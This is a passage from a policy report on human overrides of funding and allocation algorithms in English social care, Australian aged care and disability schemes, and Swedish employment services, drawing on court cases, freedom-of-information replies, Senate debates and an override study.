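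Some councils have treated an indicative budget as a limit. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against councils, criticised Wiltshire for a policy of budget bands that worked as a cap. A council may use bands only as a guide.

These rules protect the individual's budget. They don't oblige a council to count its adjustments or to learn from them.

### How far the two budgets diverge

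Series and Clements (2013), in *Putting the cart before the horse*, sent freedom of information requests to 20 councils to find out how the systems worked. Some councils refused to disclose the details. Series wrote on her blog, The Small Places (2013), that overall the systems did not accurately predict personal budgets. Some client groups received much less than the system had indicated.

Totals can hide large differences between indicative and agreed budgets in individual cases. In Hartlepool in 2009/10, indicative budgets came to 1.08 times agreed budgets overall. But when Slasberg, Beresford and Schofield examined 512 individual cases, they found that in about 9% the indicative budget was at least five times the agreed one.

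Burke and Hancock's data are more recent and cover 2,257 people aged 65 or over in January 2019. The average indicative budget was £20,520 and the average agreed budget £16,671. In about 45% of cases the two were within 25% of each other, but this varied greatly by type of care:

| Main service | Indicative at least 1.75 times agreed | Within 25% | Agreed at least 1.75 times indicative |
|---|---|---|---|
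| Home care | 32% | 35% | 3% |
| Direct payment | 25% | 37% | 5% |
| Short-term residential or nursing care | 57% | 20% | 3% |
| Long-term residential care | 7% | 72% | 2% |

Large adjustments in this council were mostly downward. KM and Mrs Savva both got more than the table suggested, so their court cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. The council's data are also incomplete, since only about 30% of its older clients had an indicative budget on file.

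FACE's developers argued that a better model would close much of the gap. In *Modelling the relationship between needs and costs*, Clifford, Saunders and Gibbon (2013) applied FACE to a London council whose points system had produced the usual wide scatter, and FACE's estimates came much closer to the agreed budgets. Slasberg and colleagues replied that two councils already using FACE were no more accurate than the ten others they had data for. Part of the dispute was about how to chart the data. Burke and Hancock plotted their own data twice, first with the narrow, uneven bands that Slasberg's team had used and then with equal bands. Only the second chart showed a clear cluster in the middle.

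Both sides measured accuracy by how close the indicative figure was to the agreed budget, which is a weak test. If the people who agree the budget have already seen the indicative figure, they could anchor on it and agree a similar amount even when the model is wrong. A close match also doesn't show that the person got enough care.

### The case for a common starting figure

Councils have practical reasons to keep a formula. Kensington and Chelsea had about 5,000 recipients, and Lord Wilson accepted that costing every service from scratch would be "unacceptably laborious and expensive".

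Supporters of these systems also hoped that an algorithm would be fairer, because it would be less subjective than individual professionals and would remove inequalities between client groups with equivalent needs. Cambridgeshire defended its offer to KM on grounds of equity between its disabled clients, not lack of money. In Control (2017) adds that a council must set amounts it can afford because it has to provide for everyone who needs support.

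A council's formula gives the same starting figure to people with the same answers, but that figure differs between councils. In a 2012 study cited by Burke and Hancock, Asthana ran two example clients through the systems of 33 councils. The indicative budgets ranged from £41 to £410 for one client and from £16 to £331 for the other.

Later adjustments can also undo the consistency. Some councils in Series and Clements's research used a single table for everyone and then gave certain groups much less than it indicated. Comparing the awards with the table's common figures reveals this difference. But if such a council refitted its table separately for each group, the lower awards would become the new indicative budgets and the comparison would no longer show the difference.

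### Who may change the figure now

Recent replies to freedom of information requests show three councils handling adjustments differently.

Suffolk uses Formulate, a commercial tool supplied by Imosphere. According to Suffolk County Council's *Freedom of Information Request*, the tool converts assessed hours and activities into money at local rates. At the urban rate of £26.28, Mrs Allen's 12 hours would come to £315 a week, and her worker's figure of 20 hours would come to £526. For people living in the community, the tool currently prices a carer who stays awake all night at £0, so staff would have to add that cost during planning.

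Suffolk's staff may adjust the estimate to reach a sufficient budget, subject to spot checks and local approval. The council has not set a percentage above which a difference counts as too large. It last changed the tool's settings in October 2025, and it lists changes to things such as rates, caps and reductions. It could not supply totals comparing estimated budgets with actual costs, and it said for every type of service that accuracy is not measured through the tool's configuration. Without that comparison, it would be hard to learn anything from the adjustments.

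Wigan Council also treats its indicative figure as a guide, with no set tolerance, and bases the final budget on the actual cost of care. Its resource allocation system makes no deduction for unpaid help. In KM's case, allowing for such help would have lowered the table's figure by £15,000. If Wigan's staff make that allowance during planning, many of their adjustments will correct the same known omission.

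Lincolnshire is a traceable case of staff corrections helping to change a model, although the council scrapped its points system instead of refitting it. Lincolnshire County Council's *The use of the Resource Allocation System*, a reply from February 2026, describes practitioners' complaints that the system was difficult to use, needed a lot of manual adjustment and did not always reflect actual need. The council reviewed it in 2022–23 and replaced it with a ready reckoner in September 2023.

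Lincolnshire's practitioners now estimate the hours of care that family and community can't cover, and the tool calculates their cost. Unlike in the experiments where workers gave their estimate first, the tool doesn't then produce its own estimate of the hours. Workers therefore aren't swayed by a model's estimate, but their own goes unchallenged.

The approval rules also make it more work to raise an indicative budget than to lower it. A final cost above the indicative budget has to go through the council's authorisation scheme, while staff can make some changes within the budget without a reassessment. This is understandable when public money is at stake, but it means that agreed budgets will tend to leave out some of the increases that staff thought necessary.

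### Refitting to agreed budgets

In Burke and Hancock's figures, the council's indicative budgets totalled 1.23 times its agreed budgets. If the cap is ignored, the council could recalibrate the tool to make the totals match by cutting the price of a point from £147.11 to about £120. The average indicative budget would fall by £3,849, and the tool would look more accurate.

The lower price would be an improvement if the agreed budgets were lower because the old price was too high, because relatives were doing more than the questionnaire recorded, or because planners found cheaper services that met the same needs.

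But managers may also have cut budgets to save money, or planners may have left out hours because no local agency had a carer free. BASW England's *An Ethical Approach to Meeting Needs in Adult Social Care* (2022), guidance from the social workers' professional association, responds to concerns that financial pressure is leading to unjust decisions and unmet need. Duffy and Etherington's *A Fair Budget* (2012) warned of a grave danger that councils were using these systems to make illegal cuts. Such cuts would carry over into later estimates, like the 2 hours that the manager took off Mrs Allen's care.

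The actual cost of care could also serve as the label, instead of the agreed budget. The care these people were receiving cost £18,896 a year on average, about £2,200 more than the agreed budgets. Burke and Hancock suggest that needs or prices may have changed after the council agreed the budget. Fitting to actual cost would raise the price of a point from £120 to about £135.

A single lower price would also create new errors, because most estimates for long-term residential care were already close and a cut of nearly a fifth would make many of them too low. Setting a separate price for each service would require knowing which service the person will use, and the council calculates the indicative budget before that is decided. People with similar needs may go into a care home or stay at home, at very different costs.

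Repeated refitting could make matters worse, depending on how panels work. Suppose a panel always takes about 19% off the tool's figure. The first refit lowers the average indicative budget from £20,520 to £16,671, the panel takes off another 19%, and the second refit lowers it to about £13,500, although nobody's needs have changed. If the panel instead costs each support plan independently, as *KM* requires, the agreed budgets stay the same and the table stops changing after one refit. This legal requirement therefore also prevents refitting from repeatedly lowering budgets, provided that staff don't work backwards from the indicative figure when they cost the plan.

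Recalibration probably makes the tool better at predicting the budget the council will agree, which helps people who need a realistic figure to plan their care. There is much less reason to think it makes the tool better at measuring need, because none of these comparisons checked whether the agreed budget was enough.

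## Australian aged care and disability funding: removing the override

Since 1 November 2025, Australian aged-care assessors have had to accept the home-care level an algorithm assigns, even if they disagree with it, whereas English social workers can change an indicative care budget while planning the care. The Australian rule took effect with a new Aged Care Act and a new home-care programme, Support at Home. Staff could override an earlier version of the same tool, so Australia has tried both an advisory and a binding output within about two years.

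### From interview to funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital form that an assessor fills in while interviewing an older person. The assessor can add any of 11 clinically validated tests. An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate hearing in 2026 that a complex assessment can take up to three hours and that assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone.

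Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information describe three layers in the algorithm:

- **Functional ability:** what the person can and can't do.
- **Needs already met:** how far existing help covers what the person can't do.
- **Compounding factors:** whatever makes a case more complex than others with the same abilities and the same help.

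The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, set out the layers for ability and met needs. The Rules omit the regression equations that use past records to estimate how much each compounding factor should add.

The algorithm then classifies the person as ineligible for ongoing help, places them in the basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or assigns them one of eight Support at Home funding levels. A separate algorithm sets their priority in the queue.

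The assessor can also type notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If Mrs Allen lived in Australia, her assessor could write a paragraph about her falls on the way to the bathroom without affecting her level. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the hearing that it wasn't practical to feed free text into the algorithm. The notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards, so Mrs Allen's plan could cover her needs at night even though her funding didn't account for them.

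In February 2026, an MP asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care". The aged care minister, Sam Rae, replied that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This differs from worker-first order because the assessor records answers about the person but never has to name a level, so the file contains no independent professional figure to compare with the algorithm's.

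### The trial and the advice that came with it

The department began building prototypes in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people, and the assessors could override the result. HelloCare (2026) reports that one of the tool's designers called the final system a betrayal of the working group's plan for a tool that incorporated assessors' notes and adjustments.

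A three-month national trial followed in April 2023, mainly to collect data for refining the classification system, and produced 22,002 assessments. In Hansard's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026), Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, said the department had confirmed that the trial never tested the algorithm.

Assessors in the trial also recorded the services they recommended. If Ruston's account is right, they did so without seeing the algorithm's funding level, which makes their recommendations unusually good evidence of what professionals thought. But they recommended services rather than funding levels, and the department was still working out how to convert one into the other when Taylor Fry, an actuarial consultancy, reviewed the data.

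Taylor Fry found that assessors rarely used some of the clinical tests. Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, completed each of the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression. The consultants thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for those tests, but it left a small sample for estimating how much such conditions should add to someone's funding. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

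The consultants considered it prudent to run a new classification system for a period without letting it determine funding. Their opinion on the data mainly concerned a system working alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. Their remit did not cover whether the system could do without a human decision-maker, and they urged the department to validate the data further before acting on their views.

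They were in effect describing a comparison between the algorithm's level and a person's level for the same case. At the time, the department planned to test the models extensively and use the results to decide how much final responsibility a human should keep.

But officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. That budget came out in May 2024, and the department planned to start using the framework on 1 July. On this account, the government decided before staff had overridden any results in ordinary use.

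### The override button after November 2025

The department told assessment organisations about the restriction just before the new Act took effect. The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for residential care and for short-term programmes, such as restorative and end-of-life care. They could no longer use it to change an ongoing home-care level, for example from 3 to 4. The department also said assessors couldn't override results for First Nations people, though they should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

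Assessors who pressed the override button still had to give a reason. From 1 November, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor the button's use as part of managing its contracts with assessment organisations. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" to overrides that broke the new guidance. The reasons assessors gave might have provided evidence of the algorithm's faults, but the department could now use them to identify assessors who had broken the guidance.

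The department said it would monitor the algorithm's outcomes, update the algorithm regularly and welcome feedback by email. But an email about a general problem is harder to analyse than an override, which is linked to a specific case, with the assessment answers and the level the assessor thought was right.

According to the department's question-and-answer sheet, if an assessor or delegate disagreed with the result, the older person could ask for a review within 28 days of receiving the decision. The sheet gave assessors and delegates no equivalent way to challenge a result because their judgement differed, although a delegate could request the correction of an error within 42 days of the decision.

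### The unknown override rate

Data from July 2024 to November 2025 should have shown how often assessors disagreed with the tool, and in which cases. Officials at the Senate hearing couldn't say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome, and none of the four senators who later debated a bill to restore the override cited an override rate. The government claimed that the tool fails only a few people, which an override rate of 1% would have supported and a rate of 20% would have made hard to defend.

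The department told the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), which reports this, doesn't say whether the records used included overrides.

Analysts could have used only the assessment answers to estimate how many people would be assigned to each level and what that would cost, but overrides would then have had no influence. If they had instead fitted the algorithm to the levels that delegates finally approved, overrides would have counted, but so would every level that staff had accepted because it was already on the screen. They would have learned most by studying the overrides separately. For instance, if staff had overridden 5% of 200,000 results, analysts could have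 searched those 10,000 cases for answers associated with overrides.

Even a complete set of overrides would have needed converting to the levels used in Support at Home. In 2024–25 assessors were placing people in the old Home Care Packages, which had four levels, while Support at Home has eight, so an override from level 2 to level 3 doesn't correspond neatly to a step in the new programme.

Since November 2025, the records of ongoing care have been even less useful. They contain people's answers and the levels the algorithm derived from them, but no alternative levels chosen by a person. A model fitted to these levels would learn to reproduce the existing algorithm.

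### Editing the answers instead

The department restored some flexibility on 29 June 2026 by allowing changes to the algorithm's inputs rather than its result. Until then, the software locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it. A delegate can now return the assessment to the assessor, who can amend the answers, and the algorithm then runs again. The delegate sees both the original and the revised result.

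Correcting the assessment answers is a sensible way to fix mistakes in them. Suppose Mrs Allen's assessor forgot to record that she had fallen. Correcting that answer might give her a higher level without anyone overruling the algorithm. But if every answer is right and the algorithm gives too little weight to confusion at night, editing her answers could help her only if the edits were false.

Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, wrote on LinkedIn that the change was "not really a fix". The Medical Republic quotes her calling it a workaround that creates extra inefficiencies and spares the department from admitting there is a problem. She is right about the inefficiency, because two people have to handle the form again to do what an override would do in one step.

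If the department keeps the changed answers as well as the paired results, analysts could still see which questions assessors most often get wrong and reword them. Cases where the level stays the same after an amendment, which the training materials acknowledge can happen, may be the most informative. Some of these amendments will be trivial corrections, but in other cases a delegate will have thought the result looked wrong and found that no truthful change to the form would alter it. Those cases point to a fault in the algorithm, but only if the delegate writes down what seemed wrong.

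### What the reviews show

An older person who disputes a level can ask the department to review it. HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026) reports 989 requests between November 2025 and mid-June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is nine or ten times the earlier monthly rate.

The government has cited the low rate of formal reviews as evidence that the system works. If assessors were still completing about 200,000 assessments a year, 989 review requests would be fewer than one per hundred. But the rate could also be low because the process is hard to use, as some in the sector told HelloCare. Greens Senator Penny Allman-Payne said a review takes at least 90 days. People who are frail or confused are among those most likely to need a higher level and least likely to pursue a review.

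At the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered around 800 review requests and finalised 181. It had changed the decision in 24 of those cases (13%). The Act requires classification decisions to follow the criteria in the Rules, so a reviewer who must apply the same criteria can correct a wrong answer on the form but can't reject the level that correct answers produce. The 157 unchanged decisions therefore don't show whether the algorithm gives people enough care.

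Individual cases suggest that some errors are large. Independent senator David Pocock told the Senate about a woman in her 70s who had got lost in her own neighbourhood, had stopped eating and was in hospital with confusion and an infected wound. The algorithm gave her level 1, which he said meant less than two hours of care a week, and the hospital couldn't safely discharge her. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, says it has given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

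These examples can reveal faults but can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people who get too much funding rarely complain. They have led to at least one change. On 4 June 2026 Rae announced a special priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after months of cases in which the tool had failed to reflect how urgently they needed help. The pathway affects how quickly people get care, not how much they get. It is the clearest Australian example of a correction changing the rules, and it came from public complaints rather than anything assessors had entered in the tool.

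### The case for a binding result

The government's main argument is equal treatment. Senator Nita Green told the Senate that under the old packages, people with very similar needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, level 4 packages, the highest level, made up 20–25% of approvals nationally but as much as 60% in some jurisdictions. She argued that a binding classification gives people with the same clinical characteristics the same result.

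Allman-Payne replied that one area may have more people with complex needs. She is right that the figures compare places rather than people with the same answers. The department probably has the data for a better test, which would measure how much approved levels varied between assessors for people with near-identical answers in 2024–25.

A binding algorithm also can't remove all the variation between assessors. Two assessors may judge the same person's abilities differently, and one of them may never have seen the person's home because the interview was by phone. Assessors can no longer change the level the algorithm assigns, but they still use discretion when they answer the assessment questions, where it is harder to see.

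The other main argument for removing the override is financial. Greg Pugh, the department official responsible for home support, said the old system had given some people more funding than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion of unspent money in clients' accounts. The unspent money is decent evidence that some packages were larger than people could use, although a shortage of carers could also explain it. Green said that restoring assessors' discretion would be expensive and would lengthen waits by an estimated five months.

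Rae put the cost at A$6–11 billion, a figure that Egan (2026) calls unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. An estimate that large makes sense only if the department expects assessors to raise many more levels than they lower. Allman-Payne took the expected cost as a sign that the government had designed the tool to save money. It could equally mean that assessors would be too generous because they don't have to find the money.

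With a limited budget, a higher level for one person can mean a longer wait for somebody else, and Mrs Allen's assessor can't see who else is waiting. This is a good reason not to automatically fund whatever level an assessor recommends, but the recommendation is still worth recording. The department could ask assessors to record their own level before running the algorithm, keep funding people at the algorithm's level, and study the difference. That would preserve equal treatment and require little beyond staff time. A minister might not welcome the results, because they would show how many people assessors thought the algorithm had underfunded.

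The department's legal argument is stronger than some critics allow. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules sets criteria for each level, and the department says these leave no room to approve a different one. A rule can prohibit overrides without mentioning them. If it states that a person who meets certain criteria has level 3, a delegate who grants level 4 is departing from it. The Ombudsman also concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the result. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objects that the section never mentions overriding and that the committee which scrutinised the Rules heard nothing about a ban. This complaint is better understood as one about scrutiny, since Parliament could examine the Rules without noticing their effect on professional judgement.

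### The Senate's bill

On 2 July 2026 the Senate voted 32 to 20 for a bill to restore the override. Ruston had introduced it with the support of the Greens and Pocock, and only Labor, the governing party, opposed it. The bill would let assessors depart from the algorithm's classification. Decision notices would have to explain how the algorithm was used and how the assessor's judgement affected the outcome. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm had assigned them the wrong level could seek a new assessment.

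Aged Care Insite says the override power applies when the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority, which would let assessors raise a level but not lower it. The wording discussed in the Senate was broader. Ruston spoke of overriding or adjusting an outcome that the assessor's clinical judgement shows to be wrong, and Green objected that neither the tool nor the rules could limit the assessor's discretion. Under that wording, an assessor could also lower a level.

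Most changes would probably be increases, because assessors meet the person who would lose from a reduction. Refitting a model to one-sided overrides can make it drift. If assessors could only increase funding, they also could not offset those increases in the budget with reductions elsewhere.

The proposed notices would make each override easier to interpret because they would show both the algorithm's role and the assessor's reasoning. However, they are meant to inform the older person, and a department could send thousands of them without analysing them together.

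The bill is unlikely to become law. AAP's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* reports that Labor has the numbers to block it in the House of Representatives. In August the Senate also agreed to a motion against automated assessments, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Labor humiliation*, but a motion can't give assessors a new legal power.

### Opening the algorithm to outsiders

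Pocock complained that when senators asked how the algorithm worked, officials called it commercial in confidence and warned that people could game it. The worry about gaming has some basis, since American caseworkers raised children's scores to secure foster payments, and staff have more reason to do this when the result is binding. But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding honest mistakes.

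One official had been more relaxed in private, writing in an internal email in October 2025 that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official added that leaving the regression equations out of the Rules followed the approach used for AN-ACC, the algorithm for funding residential care.

The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, nearly a year after its results became binding. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce people's results. Reproducing results would let a researcher change one answer, such as whether a person wakes confused, and see whether the person's level changes.

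On 26 October, the Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The Ombudsman also found that the department hadn't complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that had automated the recovery of welfare debts with devastating results. The first was that people affected by an automated decision should be able to seek a review and read a plain-language explanation, and that anyone should be able to inspect the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was that the government should assign an organisation to check such decisions.

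The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation. It cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones in its defence, but the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

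The investigation makes a strong case about accountability, but it didn't test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong. That is the central factual question in the dispute, and answering it would require clinicians to reassess a random sample of older people without seeing the algorithm's results.

A Senate committee made a similar recommendation in November. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, and found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays and driving up costs. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) also lists flaws in the tool among the causes of people's decline, along with long waits, co-payments and rising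 prices, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the algorithm. Pocock said that people had been going into hospital to get a priority assessment for the last few years. That practice began before the override was removed.

### The escalation route planned for January 2027

On the morning of the Senate vote, the government promised its own remedy. A delegate would be able to refer a case to the System Governor (the department's secretary), who could change the outcome. In this report's terms, that is an exception request. The government expects to allow these referrals from January 2027.

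Rae said it would apply to a small number of people whose needs the tool "doesn't neatly capture". Kate Chaney (2026), an independent MP, objected that it covers only "clearly incorrect" results. Sector leaders wanted professional judgement to be available in every assessment.

A single office that received all the requests could notice that many concern the same condition, which is harder to see across thousands of separate overrides. But the narrow threshold would hide small errors that affect many people. If the algorithm gave everyone with night-time confusion two hours a week too little, no single result would look clearly incorrect, so few delegates would escalate these cases, although the total shortfall could be far larger than Donna's.

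The government has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, due for publication in the first half of 2027. If both timetables hold, the reviewers will have at most a few months of escalated cases. The overrides from 2024–25 would give them much more evidence if the department kept the reasons for them.

### Disability budgets and the new assessment

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, is moving towards a similar design. Its planners have traditionally decided which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for each participant and built the budget from those supports. This gives planners wide discretion. It also produces an itemised record, so if a planner refuses a piece of equipment or ten hours of support, the participant can see what is missing and dispute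 the decision.

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes a shift to computer-guided tools that generate a budget after an assessment of the person's support needs. The planned assessment is the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). Staff will reportedly be able to approve the budget or request a new assessment, but not change the amount.

Legislation has moved in the same direction. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Legislation to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate* announces a 2026 bill that clarifies how "support determinations" work and whom they apply to, and outlines safeguards for participants who need care around the clock. The government says the bill will make the scheme safer, clearer and more sustainable. Weisenberger (2026), in *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, argues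 that removing humans from the process will damage people's lives. Chaney adds that the aged-care remedy does nothing to prevent the same situation in the NDIS.

A power to request a new assessment resembles the aged-care edits, but it could produce better evidence because the new assessment may come from another person starting afresh, rather than from revising one assessor's answers. If the agency kept both assessments, it could measure how much I-CAN scores depend on who does the interview. It still wouldn't learn whether the budget formula turns accurate scores into adequate amounts, because a correct second assessment would go through the same formula.

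Selectively repeating assessments could also distort budgets. Suppose each person's support costs A$100,000 a year, and an honest assessment is equally likely to lead to a budget of A$90,000 or A$110,000. If everyone who gets the lower figure is reassessed once and everyone else keeps the higher one, the average final budget is A$105,000, even though every assessment was honest and the formula didn't change. If staff instead sent back only the high budgets, the average would be A$95,000. Aged-care delegates would create the same kind of bias if they returned only surprisingly high or only surprisingly low results.

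The appeal tribunal's powers matter for the same reason. In a full merits review, an Australian tribunal can ordinarily replace an agency's decision with its own. For an itemised NDIS plan, it could decide that a participant needs ten more hours of support and explain why, which would correct the budget and document the planner's mistake. A tribunal that could only order another assessment could do neither. It would have to send the participant back through the same formula, even if it were convinced that the formula undervalues a certain kind of support.

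## Employment offices: caseworkers who depart from the recommended support

Swedish employment caseworkers can reject the support that an allocation model recommends, a power that Australia took away from its aged-care assessors. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) found that they did so in 13.5% of cases in 2022. The agency assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, which let Rambjer estimate the effect of the overrides. On average, they slightly worsened both the targeting of help to the people most at risk and jobseekers' chances of finding work.

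Körtner and Bonoli (2021), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Delivery of Public Employment Services*, distinguish profiling models, which classify jobseekers by their risk of long-term unemployment, from targeting models, which select a programme likely to benefit them. Sweden, Poland and Austria built profiling tools and used the results to decide who got which help. A caseworker could therefore accept the model's estimate of a jobseeker's risk and still think the recommendation was wrong.

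### What the Swedish model predicts and what staff may change

*Tenure and street-level bureaucrats* reports that Sweden's employment service introduced a profiling tool in 2012 and a new one in 2020. The 2020 model scored people by adding their estimated chances of finding full-time and part-time work within six months. It used 26 inputs, including age, education, work experience and previous unemployment. The agency had little usable information about individuals, so the score depended heavily on statistics for the person's postcode.

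The model turned the score into one of three recommendations: independent job search for people with good prospects, coaching from a private firm for those in the middle, and intensive support, such as vocational training or a language course, for those with the weakest prospects. For most of 2022, anyone unemployed for less than 250 days needed a score above 0.2 to be recommended independent search. From September, the required score began rising after 180 days of unemployment, so the long-term unemployed became more likely to be recommended support.

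A caseworker then met the jobseeker remotely, usually within two weeks. The caseworker saw the recommendation but not the score, and could correct the facts and rerun the model. About 5% of the reruns at first meetings changed the recommendation. These corrections changed the model's inputs, but the agency openly allowed them.

Caseworkers could also override the result. They could freely move people between independent search and intensive support, but needed a committee's approval to give someone coaching that the model hadn't recommended. The agency strongly advised against rejecting a recommendation for coaching, and caseworkers who did so had to record a reason.

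| Model's recommendation | Searched independently | Got coaching | Got intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Coaching | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Caseworkers departed from only 9% of recommendations for independent search, but from 68% of those for coaching and 74% of those for intensive support. The 74% is probably too high. The agency's data had no field for the caseworker's final decision, so Rambjer generally counted people as searching independently if they started no programme within three months. Someone who found a job before a course began would therefore count as an override.

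The recommendation seems not to have influenced caseworkers' decisions in borderline cases. It switches from a programme to independent search at the cutoff, but the share of people whom caseworkers put in a programme changes smoothly across it.

### Why a perfect risk prediction can misallocate places

The Swedish government wants the agency to give priority to people at high risk of long-term unemployment and also to raise employment overall. These aims can conflict even if the model predicts risk perfectly. Suppose the agency has 100 places on a course and three groups of 100 jobseekers:

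| Group | Find work without the course | Find work with the course | Extra people in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| C | 80 | 82 | 2 |

A model that ranks people by risk gives every place on the course to group A, and 15 + 30 + 80 = 125 people find work. If the places went to group B instead, 10 + 55 + 80 = 145 people would find work. The model's risk estimates are all correct, but it doesn't estimate how much the course would help.

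Whether group B should get the places depends on how much the agency values need. Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a place as

α × (1 − chance of work without help) + (1 − α) × (gain from the programme)

where α is the weight on need, between 0 and 1. For group A this is 0.9α + 0.05(1 − α), and for group B it is 0.7α + 0.25(1 − α). The two are equal when α is 0.5. An agency that puts more than half the weight on need should choose group A, and one that puts less than half should choose group B.

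Rambjer proves that ranking by risk is best at every cutoff only if the gain from the programme falls steadily as people's chances of finding work without it rise. This condition fails in the example, where the gains are 5, 25 and 2. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every pair of individuals as well as on average.

Caseworkers can still make useful overrides. For example, a caseworker might learn that an employer will hire a man in group C as soon as he has a forklift licence. The caseworker would then be right to send him on a forklift course, even though the model is correct that people like him usually find work without help. But to make such decisions well, the caseworker has to judge what would happen both with and without the course, which is harder than predicting risk.

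### Whether overrides sent help to those most in need

Rambjer measured need by looking at the people left to search for work alone. If a caseworker and the model each leave 87 of 100 people without a programme, and more of the model's 87 would have found work on their own, the model has done better at saving places for people who needed them.

The selective labels problem arises here because nobody can observe how people who entered a programme would have done without one. Rambjer used a method economists had developed to study bail decisions. Among people above a given score, she compared caseworkers who left different shares of the group to search alone. For each caseworker, she plotted that share against the proportion of those searching alone who found full-time work within six months. Extending the line to a share of 100% estimates how the whole group would have done without programmes.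 Repeating this at many scores shows how well the model would have done at each caseworker's own rate of assigning programmes.

On this measure, caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points (2.2%) worse than the model, and only 20% of them did better than it. Caseworkers still did 0.5 points better than random assignment, while the model did 1.8 points better.

The agency's rule about duration also reduced the model's advantage over random assignment by about 1 point, nearly as much as the caseworkers' overrides did. If the agency had ranked people by the original score, without raising the threshold for those unemployed longer, the model would have beaten random assignment by 2.8 points. The rule moved places towards people who had already been out of work for a long time and away from new jobseekers at high risk.

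### Whether overrides got more people into work

Departing from the model's ranking by need could be justified if it gave places to the people who would benefit most. Rambjer couldn't measure each person's benefit, so she compared total employment among clients of caseworkers who often overrode the model with total employment among clients of caseworkers who seldom did.

Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered the share of people in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points, or 2.6%. Within 12 months the estimated fall was about 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant, with a margin of error from a loss of roughly 2 points to a gain of just under 1. Cumulative earnings were about 3% lower over both periods.

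The short follow-up matters because most overrides put people into programmes, and people on a course have less time to look for work. When Rambjer excluded those still in a programme at the follow-up date, the six-month loss was only slightly smaller. She also found that most of the loss came from whom caseworkers chose for programmes, not how many people they sent. But a vocational course whose benefits appear only in the second or third year would still look like a failure in these data.

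The result for benefit is therefore weaker than the result for need. It is good evidence that overrides lowered employment in the first six months, but it doesn't establish that they did so in the long run. Rambjer's separate estimates for overrides that gave help and those that withheld it are too imprecise to show which kind lowered employment.

### How far the assumptions hold

Both comparisons depend on caseworkers having similar clients. Jobseekers book a free meeting slot without knowing who will take it, and the agency then distributes the slots among caseworkers unsystematically. Rambjer tested whether characteristics such as age, education and being an immigrant predicted how often a person's caseworker overrode the model. Together they did not (p = 0.53), although they strongly predicted the model's score.

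The comparison also assumes that caseworkers affect employment only through the decisions being compared. This is more plausible in Sweden than in most places, because private firms do the coaching and a separate unit checks whether people are applying for jobs. However, caseworkers choose among the intensive programmes. If those who override most also choose worse courses, the comparison will wrongly attribute the effect of those courses to the overrides. Rambjer found little relationship between a caseworker's override rate and the employment of clients in programmes. This is reassuring but indirect evidence, because caseworkers send different kinds of people to programmes.

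The measure of need also assumes that a straight line fitted to the data continues beyond them. The line only has to extend a short distance, because caseworkers left between 71% and 97% of their clients to search for work alone. The evidence is much less informative without this assumption. When Rambjer instead assumed the best and worst possible outcomes for the people she couldn't observe, the resulting range included the estimates for both the model and the caseworkers.

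The study covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers, all at central offices that hold remote meetings. It leaves out people under 25, many people with a history of long-term unemployment, and people who went to a local office, often because they needed an interpreter or had no electronic ID. Caseworkers may have more information about these groups that the model lacks, so the results may not apply to them.

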